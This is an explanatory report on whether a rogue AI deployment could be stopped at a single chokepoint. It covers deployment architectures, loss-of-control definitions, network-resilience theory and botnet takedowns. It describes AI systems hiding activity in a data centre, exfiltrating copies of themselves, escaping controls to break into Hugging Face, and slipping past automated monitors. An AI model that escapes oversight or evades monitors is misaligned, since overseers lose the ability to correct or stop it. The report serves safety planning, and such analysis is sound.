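# Can a Rogue AI Deployment Be Shut Down at a Single Chokepoint?

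## What a single chokepoint is, and which AI deployments have one

A chokepoint is a single component whose loss stops the whole system. If a website runs on one server, that server is its chokepoint. A file that ten thousand people have copied to their own computers has none. An AI deployment's chokepoint might be the developer's servers, a data centre's power supply, or a machine that directs the others. Whether switching off computers would stop a misbehaving AI system depends on where it runs, who controls the machines, and whether it could start again somewhere else.

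In July 2026, Representative Lieu drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill that would require certain entities to maintain the technical capability to shut down certain technology. According to the German broadcaster DW, the bill's sponsors want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to make a private company switch off one of its AI models or tools. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

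Specialists disagree about whether such a switch could exist. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" but a global one is "an almost impossible thing to do". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the image of a single switch is reductive because so many interconnected technologies are involved. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is no single plug to pull because strong systems run across many computers. Much of this disagreement arises because people have different deployments in mind.

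### Rogue deployment and loss of control

A rogue deployment is an AI system running without the oversight its developer or operator meant it to have. The term comes from Redwood Research's June 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which gives three examples: an AI that hacks its data centre and runs itself while hiding the activity, an AI that copies itself to outside servers nobody monitors, and a thief who steals a model and runs it elsewhere. The essay distinguishes internal rogue deployments, which run inside the developer's own data centre, from external ones, which run on hardware the developer does not control. Internal deployments may be harder to prevent, but they are easier to end because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut all of it down, though this would be disruptive. They range in size from a program using part of a job's authorised 100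 hours of chip time to one that has taken over most of a data centre.

Loss of control is more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines it as a situation in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If the only remedy were to black out a country, the situation would meet the first definition because the remedy is so costly, but arguably not the second, because there would still be a clear path. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, surveyed the existing definitions and found them so varied that it proposed its own scale, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The first definition is more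 useful here because a shutdown is an attempt to regain control, and judging that attempt includes judging its cost.

A rogue deployment does not always mean loss of control. An engineer who finds an unmonitored copy of a model on a company cluster and kills the process within the hour has ended a rogue deployment easily. Loss of control can also happen without a rogue deployment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "slow capture" in which organisations rely on AI for years, let their own skills decay, and find that they can no longer manage without it. They may still have the means to shut down every AI system, but they depend on those systems too much to do it.

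### What a running model needs

A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to produce output, called serving, takes far less computing power than training it, so far more machines can run a model than could have trained it.

Running a model requires chips with enough memory to hold its weights, and power for those chips. The model also needs a network connection to receive requests or affect anything beyond its own machine. An agent, which is a model inside software that lets it carry out a series of actions with tools, also needs credentials, the passwords and keys that open accounts and services. Axios reports that Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent requires. Someone also has to pay to run the agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic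 cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the cost of running one agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 at the prices model companies charge for metered use.

Any of these needs could be a chokepoint if one party controlled the supply and the system had no substitute. The weights differ from the rest because they are a stored file. Cutting the power stops the chips but leaves the file intact on its disk, and a second copy works without the first.

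Gruetzemacher makes a similar list at the scale of whole economies and calls the items "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power, the factories that produce hardware, and autonomous robots. In this account, an advanced AI would need all five to function globally but only some of them to survive in one locality or region. If so, losing one kind of infrastructure could end an AI's worldwide operation and still leave part of it running somewhere.

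### Four architectures

Who holds the weights, and who holds the machines, largely decides whether a chokepoint exists. Four arrangements cover most of the range.

| Arrangement | Central component | What keeps going after its loss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone serves the model, from its own data centres | The developer's serving system | Nothing, provided no copy of the weights has left |
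| Another firm runs licensed, closed weights on leased hardware | One for each licensee: the leased site | The developer's own service and every other licensee |
| Many agents on separate machines call one hosted model | The hosted model | The agents' software, memory and credentials, without a model |
| Many parties hold the weights and run them on their own hardware | None | Every other copy |

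**The developer serves the model.** On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so a single order to the company serving the models in effect shut off public access to both worldwide.

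The chokepoint in that case was Anthropic's control over access, and no particular building had to lose power. A developer that serves a model from several data centres can keep serving it after losing one, so a single site's power supply may not meet the definition of a chokepoint even though the company's serving system does. The episode is also an easy case because the company complied and nothing in the account suggests that the models resisted. Cutting off customers would not stop an internal rogue deployment, which does not depend on customer access. To stop one, the developer would have to act on the machines running it.

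**A licensee runs the model.** The developer owns the weights, the licensee runs the software and holds the credentials, and a third company owns the hardware. The hardware owner can stop the deployment by cutting the power. Unless the parties built in remote authorisation, the developer may have no technical way to stop it, only a legal claim on the licensee under their contract. If there is only one licensee, operating at one site, that site is a chokepoint for the licensed deployment. If twenty licensees each run the model at their own site, someone would have to cut the power at all twenty.

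That conclusion is based more on how the parts are divided than on any recorded shutdown. In the closest published treatment, a general one titled *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe that AI deployments can span machines, organisations and jurisdictions, and that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. They do not think this makes such a network uncontrollable. Clear boundaries between the parts and an agreed procedure for authorising a joint shutdown could preserve the ability to intervene, though several parties would have to act instead of one.

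**Many agents call one hosted model.** This arrangement became widespread with OpenClaw, an open-source program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an early-2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the program runs on the user's own computer or on a virtual machine in the cloud. It keeps its memory, its instructions and a description of its owner in text files, and it calls a language model of the user's choice to decide what to do. The defaults were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. OpenClaw had millions of installations within days of attracting attention in late January 2026, and The Next Web reported that an estimated 135,000 or more instances were running by the start of April.

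Each of those instances ran on its own machine but relied on a model elsewhere for its reasoning. When thousands of instances relied on the same company, that company held a chokepoint over all of them. Anthropic used this kind of control, for commercial reasons, on April 4, 2026, when it stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw on flat-rate plans. Steinberger and an investor, Dave Morin, say they negotiated with Anthropic and delayed the change by a week. It then took effect for every subscriber on the same date, wherever their machines were.

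It was a pricing decision and did not permanently shut anything down. Users could pay by the task or buy metered access, and OpenClaw also worked with models from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and others, including models hosted on the user's own machine. If Anthropic had refused the traffic outright, agents set up to use only Claude would have stopped until their owners chose another supplier, but their files and credentials would have remained in place. A hosted model is therefore a chokepoint for agents only while they have no other model to call.

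**Nobody controls all the copies.** The fourth arrangement arises when a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, or when somebody steals a closed model and the copies spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically, but that it is unclear whether a shutdown is feasible if the AI has spread widely over personal computers. Finding the copies may be the hardest part, and the paper says this could be "effectively impossible". Open models add another difficulty because people can run and modify them with little oversight, as RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out.

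A deployment can move from one row of the table to another. Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period after a capable system escapes its operator's control, while it still depends on computers and network links that defenders can identify. The system may no longer have a chokepoint once that window closes. Gruetzemacher also expects the change to be abrupt. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread beyond two or three, because it likely involves many agents or many scattered copies.

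### The conditions a shutdown presupposes

A chokepoint may exist without anyone being able to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki find three assumptions in the common argument that computers are machines and one can simply turn them off: people recognise the danger in time, the danger lies in components that someone can reach, and interrupting those components does no more harm than leaving them alone. They accept that all three often hold, especially for a model on known infrastructure whose operators have tested their procedures.

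Even companies that look for trouble can fail to recognize it. In a risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic described testing its automated monitors on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. Axios reported that the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. RAND found that developers' safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A developer might therefore see a warning and still spend the hours when it could act arguing over what the warning meant. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem, which shortens the delay but presumably causes more false alarms.

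On reachability, they distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. A model's output may already have gone into other programs, or people may have acted on it. Switching off the model then prevents further damage but doesn't undo earlier damage.

The third assumption is that shutting the model down would do little enough harm that its owner would be willing to do it. If a hospital network or a payment system relies on the model and has no replacement, an owner with full legal authority and physical access may still hesitate. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives work against using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would hurt their competitive position and their operations. Gruetzemacher expects that cutting power to whole regions, the most extreme remedy, would harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water.

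Sienicki and Sienicki gather these considerations into one expression for the capacity to intervene:

C_int = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

Here L is the ability to locate the process, O is how observable its behaviour is, A is the availability of someone with authority to act, I is the ability to isolate or interrupt the parts, D is how far important functions depend on the system, and B is the independent fallback capacity. The function f has no specified form, so it can't be used for calculation and works best as a checklist. A chokepoint improves L and I but does little for O or A. It can also coincide with a very high D, because a service that everybody reaches through one company is often one that everybody needs. Spare capacity in the hospital makes a shutdown safer, but spare copies of the dangerous system make it harder.

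### What "shut down" can mean

People use "shut down" for three different results. Interruption means the system stops running for now. Containment means defenders have stopped it from spreading or acting, without necessarily removing it. Neutralization means removing a contained system so that it does not resume when containment ends.

Other fields already have mechanisms for interrupting a system in trouble. Gruetzemacher's examples are the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall steeply, the standards that disconnect parts of an electrical grid when its frequency drifts, and the emergency systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. All of them act automatically and allow a quick restart, on the assumption that events are moving too fast and that a pause will let people sort out the problem. That assumption suits accidents, such as automated systems whose reactions to each other escalate,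 but Gruetzemacher argues that it does not suit an AI that is working against the people trying to stop it. Against such an AI, defenders should keep each measure in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift.

In Gruetzemacher's framework, a contained AI cannot operate freely but may still exist. If the authorities restore the network and power without removing the AI, they are roughly back where they started, except that it may have learned from the failed attempt. The only sure alternative Gruetzemacher sees is to keep some of the containment in place indefinitely or replace the affected infrastructure outright. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to choose this unless the incident has already come close to an existential disaster.

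The architecture also determines which result a chokepoint delivers. A developer that holds the only copy of the weights can interrupt the model and then make the interruption permanent by deleting the file or refusing to load it again. A company that cuts off a population of agents interrupts them, but each agent's files stay on its owner's machine. Where copies have spread, seizing one computer neutralizes only one copy. A claim that a measure "would shut the AI down" is hard to assess until its author specifies which of the three results the measure would produce.

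### Why the evidence comes from botnets and armed groups

No published case describes a worldwide search of computers for an AI system that was keeping itself running. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models have improved since then. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, but one incident is not enough to establish how often a shutdown method works. Planning for such events is also new, and most of the work Gruetzemacher found on managing them had appeared within the previous year.

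However, defenders have attacked other dispersed networks at their centres many times, and researchers have studied the results. A botnet is a set of infected computers that carry out an operator's commands, usually sent through command-and-control servers. Police, companies and researchers disable these servers in operations known as takedowns. States have also killed or captured the leaders of armed and criminal groups, which researchers call leadership decapitation. Researchers in both fields measure failure by regeneration, the network's return to activity after it loses its central parts.

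In Barnett and colleagues' more pessimistic scenario, the copies of a rogue AI run on a botnet, which is one reason to take botnets seriously as a comparison. The structures are also similar. A botnet whose machines all take orders from one server resembles a crowd of agents that call one hosted model, while a botnet whose machines pass orders among themselves is closer to a model whose weights have spread. The comparison is weaker for individual machines, because a bot cut off from its operator has nothing to do, whereas each copy of an AI model has all of the model's abilities. Armed groups are a better comparison on that point, since their members can keep planning and fighting after a leader dies. But they are a worse comparison for speed of recovery, because a group has to find and train new people, while an AI needs only another copy of a file and a machine to run it on.

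## What network theory predicts when central nodes are removed

A network is a set of nodes with links between some of them. The nodes could be infected computers, gang members or AI agents, and a link could mean that two of them exchange messages. A node's degree is the number of links it has. The largest connected component is the biggest group of nodes in which every node can reach every other by following links. To study how networks fail, researchers delete nodes and measure what share of the network remains in this component. The network has broken up once that share falls to almost nothing.

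A chokepoint is a single node whose deletion breaks up the network. The simplest example is a star, with one centre linked to 100 leaves that have no links to each other. Deleting the centre leaves 100 isolated nodes. Deleting 10 of the 101 nodes at random hits the centre only about 10% of the time, and otherwise the centre and 90 leaves stay connected. The star's fragility therefore depends on whether the person deleting nodes can identify the centre. Centrally run botnets and agents that share one hosted model both have this shape.

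### Networks with hubs

Real networks are rarely stars, but many have a few nodes with far more links than the rest. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, tested what difference these hubs make. They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so nodes in both had an average of 4 links. The first was a random graph, in which they linked pairs of nodes at random and most nodes had close to the average number of links. They grew the second one node at a time and made each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs and a large majority of nodes with few links. Researchers call such a network scale-free, meaning that the number of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k (here k^-3). In 130-node examples of each type, the five best-connected nodes linked directly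 to 27% of the nodes in the random graph and more than 60% in the scale-free network.

Albert and colleagues then deleted nodes either at random, the way equipment fails, or in order, starting with the best-connected. Deleting a random 5% of the scale-free network's nodes did not change the average distance, counted in links, between those that remained, while deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. They repeated the test on a map of the internet, whose nodes were the separate networks that providers and other organisations run, and on a sample of web pages.

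| Network | Nodes | Random removal | Removal of the best-connected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scale-free network | 10,000 | Shrinks slowly, with no clear breaking point | Breaks up at 18%, or 1,800 nodes |
| Map of the internet | 6,209 | Largest component survives high losses | Breaks up at about 3%, or 190 nodes |
| Sample of the web | 325,729 | Largest component survives high losses | Breaks up at 6.7%, or 22,000 nodes |

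None of these three networks has a single chokepoint, although Albert and colleagues described scale-free networks as "extremely vulnerable" to attack. Breaking up the internet map took the removal of about 190 networks, and choosing them required the whole map. In *Random graphs as models of networks*, Newman calculated that a scale-free network breaks up after losing fewer than 3% of its nodes if they are the best-connected ones. In a network of a million nodes, that could still be almost 30,000. The artificial network lasted longer, until 18% of its nodes were removed, probably because each new node arrived with more than one link, so few nodes depended on a single neighbour.

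### How much random loss a network can survive

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a threshold for random removal that applies to networks with hubs and without them. Suppose someone follows a link from a node in the largest component to one of its neighbours. For the component to continue past that neighbour, the neighbour needs at least one other link, so neighbours must have an average degree of at least 2. Neighbours reached in this way have more links than the average node, because a node with 50 links is at the end of 50 links and a node with one link is at the end of only one. Their average degree is

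K = (mean of the squared degree) / (mean degree)

and the network holds together as long as K is above 2.

Now delete a fraction p of the nodes at random. A surviving neighbour keeps the link that led to it, and each of its other K − 1 links survives with probability 1 − p. The new average is 1 + (K − 1)(1 − p). Setting this equal to 2 gives the fraction at which the network breaks up:

p = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

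For a random graph with a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so K is 20/4 = 5. The threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. In a network of 10,000 nodes, that means removing 7,500, which leaves the other 2,500 with an average of one link each.

*Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (Albert and Barabási, 2002) and *Network resilience* (2020) also give this threshold for random graphs. It conflicts with the experiment by Albert and colleagues, who reported that their random graph broke up at 28% under both random and targeted removal. According to *Network resilience*, targeted removal breaks up a random graph much earlier than random removal does. The 28% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much random loss such a network can take.

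The formula assumes that nodes are linked at random and that closed loops are rare. The star violates the first assumption. Its K of 50.5 gives a threshold of 98%, but removing half the nodes at random has about an even chance of removing the centre, which disconnects all the remaining nodes. Botnets and AI services are also built to a plan, so a threshold calculated from their degrees alone could be badly wrong.

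In a scale-free network, the hubs make K very large. Cohen and colleagues calculated that over 99% of the internet's nodes would have to fail at random before its largest component collapsed. Link, LaViolette and colleagues (2005), in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, found this too optimistic for networks in which many nodes have only one link. In simulations with a million nodes and internet-like degrees, the largest component disappeared once about 90% of nodes had failed. When half had failed, only about 25% of the surviving nodes were still in it, and the rest had lost all their neighbours or were in small fragments.

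Targeted removal does much more damage than random removal partly because the hubs hold so many of the links. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2001) extended their method to targeted removal in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, and Albert and Barabási set out the calculation. If degrees follow a power law with exponent 2.5, about the value for the internet, the best-connected fraction f of nodes has a share of all link ends roughly equal to the cube root of f. The top 1% of nodes therefore has about 22% of them.

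The number of links lost with the hubs doesn't fully explain the collapse, however. When Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, deleted the same number of links at random, the network held. They attribute its fragility less to the hubs than to the very many nodes with few links, which have no other route once a hub is removed. Scale-free networks were no more fragile than random graphs when removal was measured by links instead of nodes. Magnien and colleagues accept the basic contrast between random and targeted removal but consider it much less striking than people generally think.

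### Regrowth after a strike

All these calculations assume that deleted nodes stay deleted and that the remaining nodes make no new links. If the population can grow back, a larger first strike delays its recovery by less than one might expect. For example, if a strike removes 90% of a population that doubles every month, the remaining tenth needs log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to return to the old size, which takes 3.3 months. Removing 99% extends the recovery to 6.6 months, and removing 99.9% extends it to about 10. Each tenfold reduction in the number of survivors adds only another 3.3 months, unless the strike leaves no survivors, in which case nothing grows back. For a population that doubles every day, these times are in days instead of months.

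Repeated strikes can shrink a population even if it doubles every month. If defenders remove 60% at the end of each month, 100 nodes grow to 200 and fall to 80, then grow to 160 and fall to 64. After ten months about 11 are left. The break-even rate is 50% a month. Removing 60% every month therefore does better in the long run than a single strike that removes 90%. These figures are simplified, since real populations run short of machines or recruits to add, and the last survivors are harder to find than the first. But regrowth does happen in practice, as when the botnet Emotet came back after police seized its control servers.

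*Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, an analysis of Brazilian police intelligence data, applies similar reasoning to criminal networks. A network takes a characteristic time to reorganise after a strike. If police can strike again within that time, they can use the calculations for fixed networks. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) models a growing organisation under a kingpin. In the model, faster recruitment lowers the chance of eradication, and police either catch the kingpin early or never do. This early opportunity resembles the self-exfiltration window that Gruetzemacher describes for an escaped AI.

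### Simulated crackdowns on a Dutch drug network

*The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014) examines what happens when a network can replace the people it loses. It reconstructs a criminal network from Dutch police intelligence and simulates several strategies for removing members, based on their position in the network or their role in the drug trade. After each removal, the missing person's contacts look for a replacement through their own acquaintances. Depending on the simulation, they prefer candidates with many contacts, prefer candidates who are socially close, or choose at random.

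The average path between members shortened after the removals, according to the summary in *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025). Replacements often link people who were previously far apart, creating shortcuts. Duijn and colleagues concluded that targeted removal could even strengthen a criminal network. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* reports that every strategy proposed in studies of Dutch drug networks was largely ineffective unless police used it in the network's earliest phase.

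The simulations assume that replacements exist and that the survivors can find them, so they show what happens if a network recovers but are weaker evidence of how often networks do. Duijn and colleagues also found that a more efficient network exposes its members more, which gives police new opportunities. They therefore expect disruption to succeed as a long-term effort.

Later simulations have mostly produced similar results. Diviák (2024), in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, based a simulation on a real street gang to examine whether recovery could leave its members more tightly connected than before. University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a study with the Dutch National Police in which network members take roles such as transporter, broker or financier. Arresting key people could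 split the network, but the remaining members often reorganised into smaller, more specialised groups. In those cases, the arrests partly achieved the aim of breaking up a large organisation but did not end the trade.

### How closely real networks match the models

The hub results have drawn two main criticisms, one about the internet and one about networks in general. In the scale-free model, the nodes with the most links also hold the network together. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that this is false for the internet's routers, the machines that pass traffic along. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, so engineers tend to put the routers with the most links at the edge, where they serve local customers, and build the core from fast routers with fewer links. Losing one of the best-connected routers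 would cut off its customers but leave the core working. The news report *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005) summarises the finding that, at the router level, the internet lacks most of the characteristics scale-free models predict.

This shows that a node's degree can be a bad measure of its importance, but it does not directly refute the 3% figure, because the nodes in the map Albert and colleagues used were whole networks, not individual routers. The maps are another source of error. Magnien and colleagues ran their tests on two router maps, one with 228,263 nodes and an average degree of 2.8, the other with 75,885 nodes and an average degree of 9.4. The two behaved very differently, and Magnien and colleagues warn that any such map gives only a partial and biased view of the internet.

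Broido and Clauset (2019) made the more general criticism in *Scale-free networks are rare*. They tested nearly 1,000 real networks from many fields and found that few had degrees that followed a power law, though the evidence was somewhat stronger for some biological and technological networks. Other researchers replied that the tests were too strict. Voitalov and colleagues allowed low-degree nodes to deviate from the power law and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. Because the limited size of a real network can hide a power law, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compared networks with smaller samples of themselves and found that many fit the scale-free pattern. The dispute over measurement continues in recent papers such as *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026).

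Whether a network follows an exact power law matters little for a shutdown, because targeted removal does more damage than random removal wherever degrees are very uneven. Magnien and colleagues examined eight real networks with very uneven degrees, some of them far from a power law, and targeted removal did more damage in every one. The difference was small in two of them, a network of film actors and a peer-to-peer file-sharing system. Their nodes averaged 77 and 219 links respectively, and networks that dense still have plenty of other routes after losing a hub.

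Police also lack the complete map that a simulation provides. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated strategies with the results of Brazilian police raids on a dark-web child-abuse forum between 2014 and 2016. Only 7.4% of the users shared relevant content. Breaking up this core group would have required targeting about 60% of its members, and the real arrests had about the same effect on it as removing members at random. Investigators can arrest only the people they identify, who may not be the best-connected.

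### Connection and function

Nearly all of this research measures whether nodes can still reach each other, but a shutdown is meant to stop what a system does. *Robustness Elasticity in Complex Networks* illustrates the difference with one day of recorded traffic on Internet2, a network with 372 routers and 495 fibre links. Of the 138,384 possible pairs of routers, only about 51% exchanged any data. Cutting the connection between two routers that exchanged no data would have reduced the network's connectivity without affecting anyone's service that day.

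Measuring only whether nodes stay connected can also understate the damage. When a busy router fails, its traffic moves to other routers, which may lack the capacity for it and fail in turn. Albert and Barabási note that their calculations leave out such cascades. Distances between nodes also grow before the network breaks up, so a service that depends on fast communication could become useless well before then. In the internet map, removing the best-connected 2.5% of nodes more than tripled the average distance, although the largest component had not yet collapsed.

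Judging strategies by function can change which one looks best. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, built a simulation from 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users of a darknet market and counted how many transactions and buyers each strategy deterred. Removing the most central users worked when done on a large scale. When the intervention reached only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade than removing central users.

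The capabilities of isolated nodes matter even more for AI. The machines in the Conficker botnet had no new orders to carry out once defenders blocked its operators' channels, but a computer with its own copy of the weights can keep running the model. If 100 such computers took instructions from a central one, removing the centre would break up the network completely, but all 100 copies could continue to run. Likewise, at the 75% threshold for a random graph, the surviving quarter of the copies could no longer coordinate on a large scale but could still act separately.

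## Botnets whose control servers were seized or blocked: Emotet, Qakbot, Conficker and GameOver Zeus

Between 2009 and 2023, defenders cut four large botnets off from the criminals who ran them. Emotet and Qakbot were controlled through servers that police could seize. Conficker had no fixed server, and in GameOver Zeus any infected machine could relay commands to the others. Models of hub removal mostly measure whether the remaining nodes can still reach each other. In these four cases, it also mattered whether anyone cleaned the infected machines and whether the people who built the botnet stayed free.

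### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, and its operators later turned it into a service for other criminals. They infected computers, mainly through emails with malicious attachments, and sold the access to groups that stole data or installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2017, Emotet disabled the network of a school district in North Carolina for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

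Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), an announcement from the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, lists their functions as managing infected computers, spreading the malware, serving criminal customers and making the network harder to take down. Control was centralized in one group, but Emotet probably had no chokepoint in the strict sense of a single machine whose loss would have stopped the whole network.

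In late January 2021, authorities from eight countries jointly took over Emotet's servers and redirected the infected machines to a police-run sinkhole. The U.S. Department of Justice counted about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. Police outside the United States also replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded in a routine update. The file cut the operators off from the machines but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

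The machines were then contained but still infected. German police used the seized infrastructure to uninstall Emotet on April 25, 2021, according to Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT, 2021). The investigators had also targeted the operators' backups. A participant quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* said that they had found and taken all of them and that recovery would be very hard.

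*Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Ukrainian police caught two people who had deployed and managed Emotet's network infrastructure, but others remained free. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told CyberScoop reporter Lyngaas that success often depends less on seizing infrastructure than on detaining the main people for a long time.

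Emotet was gone for nine and a half months after the seizure. A few leftover emails circulated in the first weeks, but *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports nothing new until November 15, 2021. By then another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled, so the new botnet did not need any of the old machines. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes the comeback as surprising because the April removal had in effect wiped out the whole original botnet.

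Emotet had previously installed TrickBot on its victims' computers, and in November 2021 TrickBot installed Emotet. Since the police file left other malware in place, some of the TrickBot infections used in the rebuilding may have originally come from Emotet. TrickBot was still available because it had survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, as Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues note. Computer Weekly reports that Kimberly Goody of the security firm Mandiant had said in January 2021 that Emotet's partners, including TrickBot and Qakbot, could be used to rebuild it.

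Demand from customers also helped to bring Emotet back. Vumetric's *Emotet botnet comeback orchestrated by Conti ransomware gang* (2021) reports that, according to researchers at the security firm AdvIntel, members of the Conti ransomware group persuaded Emotet's former operator to restart it. AdvIntel says Conti and similar groups had been left without a good source of access to victims' networks. Boyarchuk and colleagues say that other malware, including BazarLoader and IcedID, replaced Emotet for a while. Both accounts can be true if the replacements were worse than Emotet, which would also explain why customers wanted it back.

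When the new botnet appeared, Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who track Emotet, told The Record that it did not seem too large and was not yet sending spam of its own. It then grew enough to attack widely again. Boyarchuk and colleagues observed nine waves of attacks on customers of the software company VMware between January and June 2022. They counted attacks and malicious files rather than infected computers, so their figures don't show whether Emotet regained its former size.

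By June 2024, police in Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware that gives ransomware groups their first access to a network, were asking the public for information about "Odd", the person they suspected of leading Emotet. They also asked what Odd's "current product" was, which suggests that they thought the suspect had moved on from Emotet. The appeal is the newest story in The Hacker News' *Emotet* collection, so the botnet may be dormant, although a lack of news is weak evidence that nobody could revive it.

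### Qakbot

Qakbot had a similar business and structure. Its operators monitored and controlled infected machines through an online panel and gave ransomware groups access in return for part of the ransoms. Qakbot was a loader, which is malware that installs other malware, and it accounted for nearly a third of the loader infections that the security firm ReliaQuest observed in the first half of 2023 (Krebs on Security, 2023).

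The FBI got into Qakbot's control panel and obtained court approval to use it. From August 25, 2023, it redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. Seizure and removal therefore happened almost together, whereas Emotet's were three months apart. Police also seized more than 50 servers, and the operation seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Seven countries took part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

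Sources differ on how many machines the operation cleaned. The FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, and SC Media's *New QakBot phishing campaign appears, months after FBI takedown* says the operation freed all 700,000 from the botnet. Krebs on Security, however, describes the 700,000 as machines infected over the previous year and puts the number cleaned in the tens of thousands. The lower number is plausible because owners would have cleaned or replaced some of those computers before August. Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller left all other malware in place.

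Officials would not say whether they had arrested anyone. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, found that people linked to Qakbot had started a malicious email campaign with other malware in early August 2023, and that it continued through the FBI's operation. Talos concluded that the seizure had not affected the group's means of sending emails. The servers were therefore a chokepoint for the botnet but not for everything its operators did.

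Qakbot itself reappeared on December 11, 2023, three and a half months after the takedown. Microsoft found a new, low-volume campaign of malicious emails aimed at the hospitality industry. By then, other malware was probably taking over some of Qakbot's work. Trend Micro, a security company, recorded a rise in campaigns using a similar loader, Pikabot, in the last quarter of 2023 and thought it might be Qakbot's replacement. Police disrupted Pikabot in May 2024, during the first phase of Operation Endgame.

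US prosecutors say that Qakbot's alleged leader also kept working after the takedown. In May 2025, they unsealed charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow whom they accuse of having developed and controlled Qakbot since 2008. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, Gallyamov and others kept attacking companies without a botnet until at least January 2025, by tricking employees into giving them access. No court has tested these accusations, and a trial may be a long way off because prosecutors believe that Gallyamov is in Russia.

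The FBI seized more of the group's money in April 2025, and prosecutors asked a court to order the forfeiture of cryptocurrency worth over $24 million. That total includes the cryptocurrency seized in 2023, now valued at a much higher bitcoin price, so adding the earlier $8.6 million would count the 2023 seizure twice.

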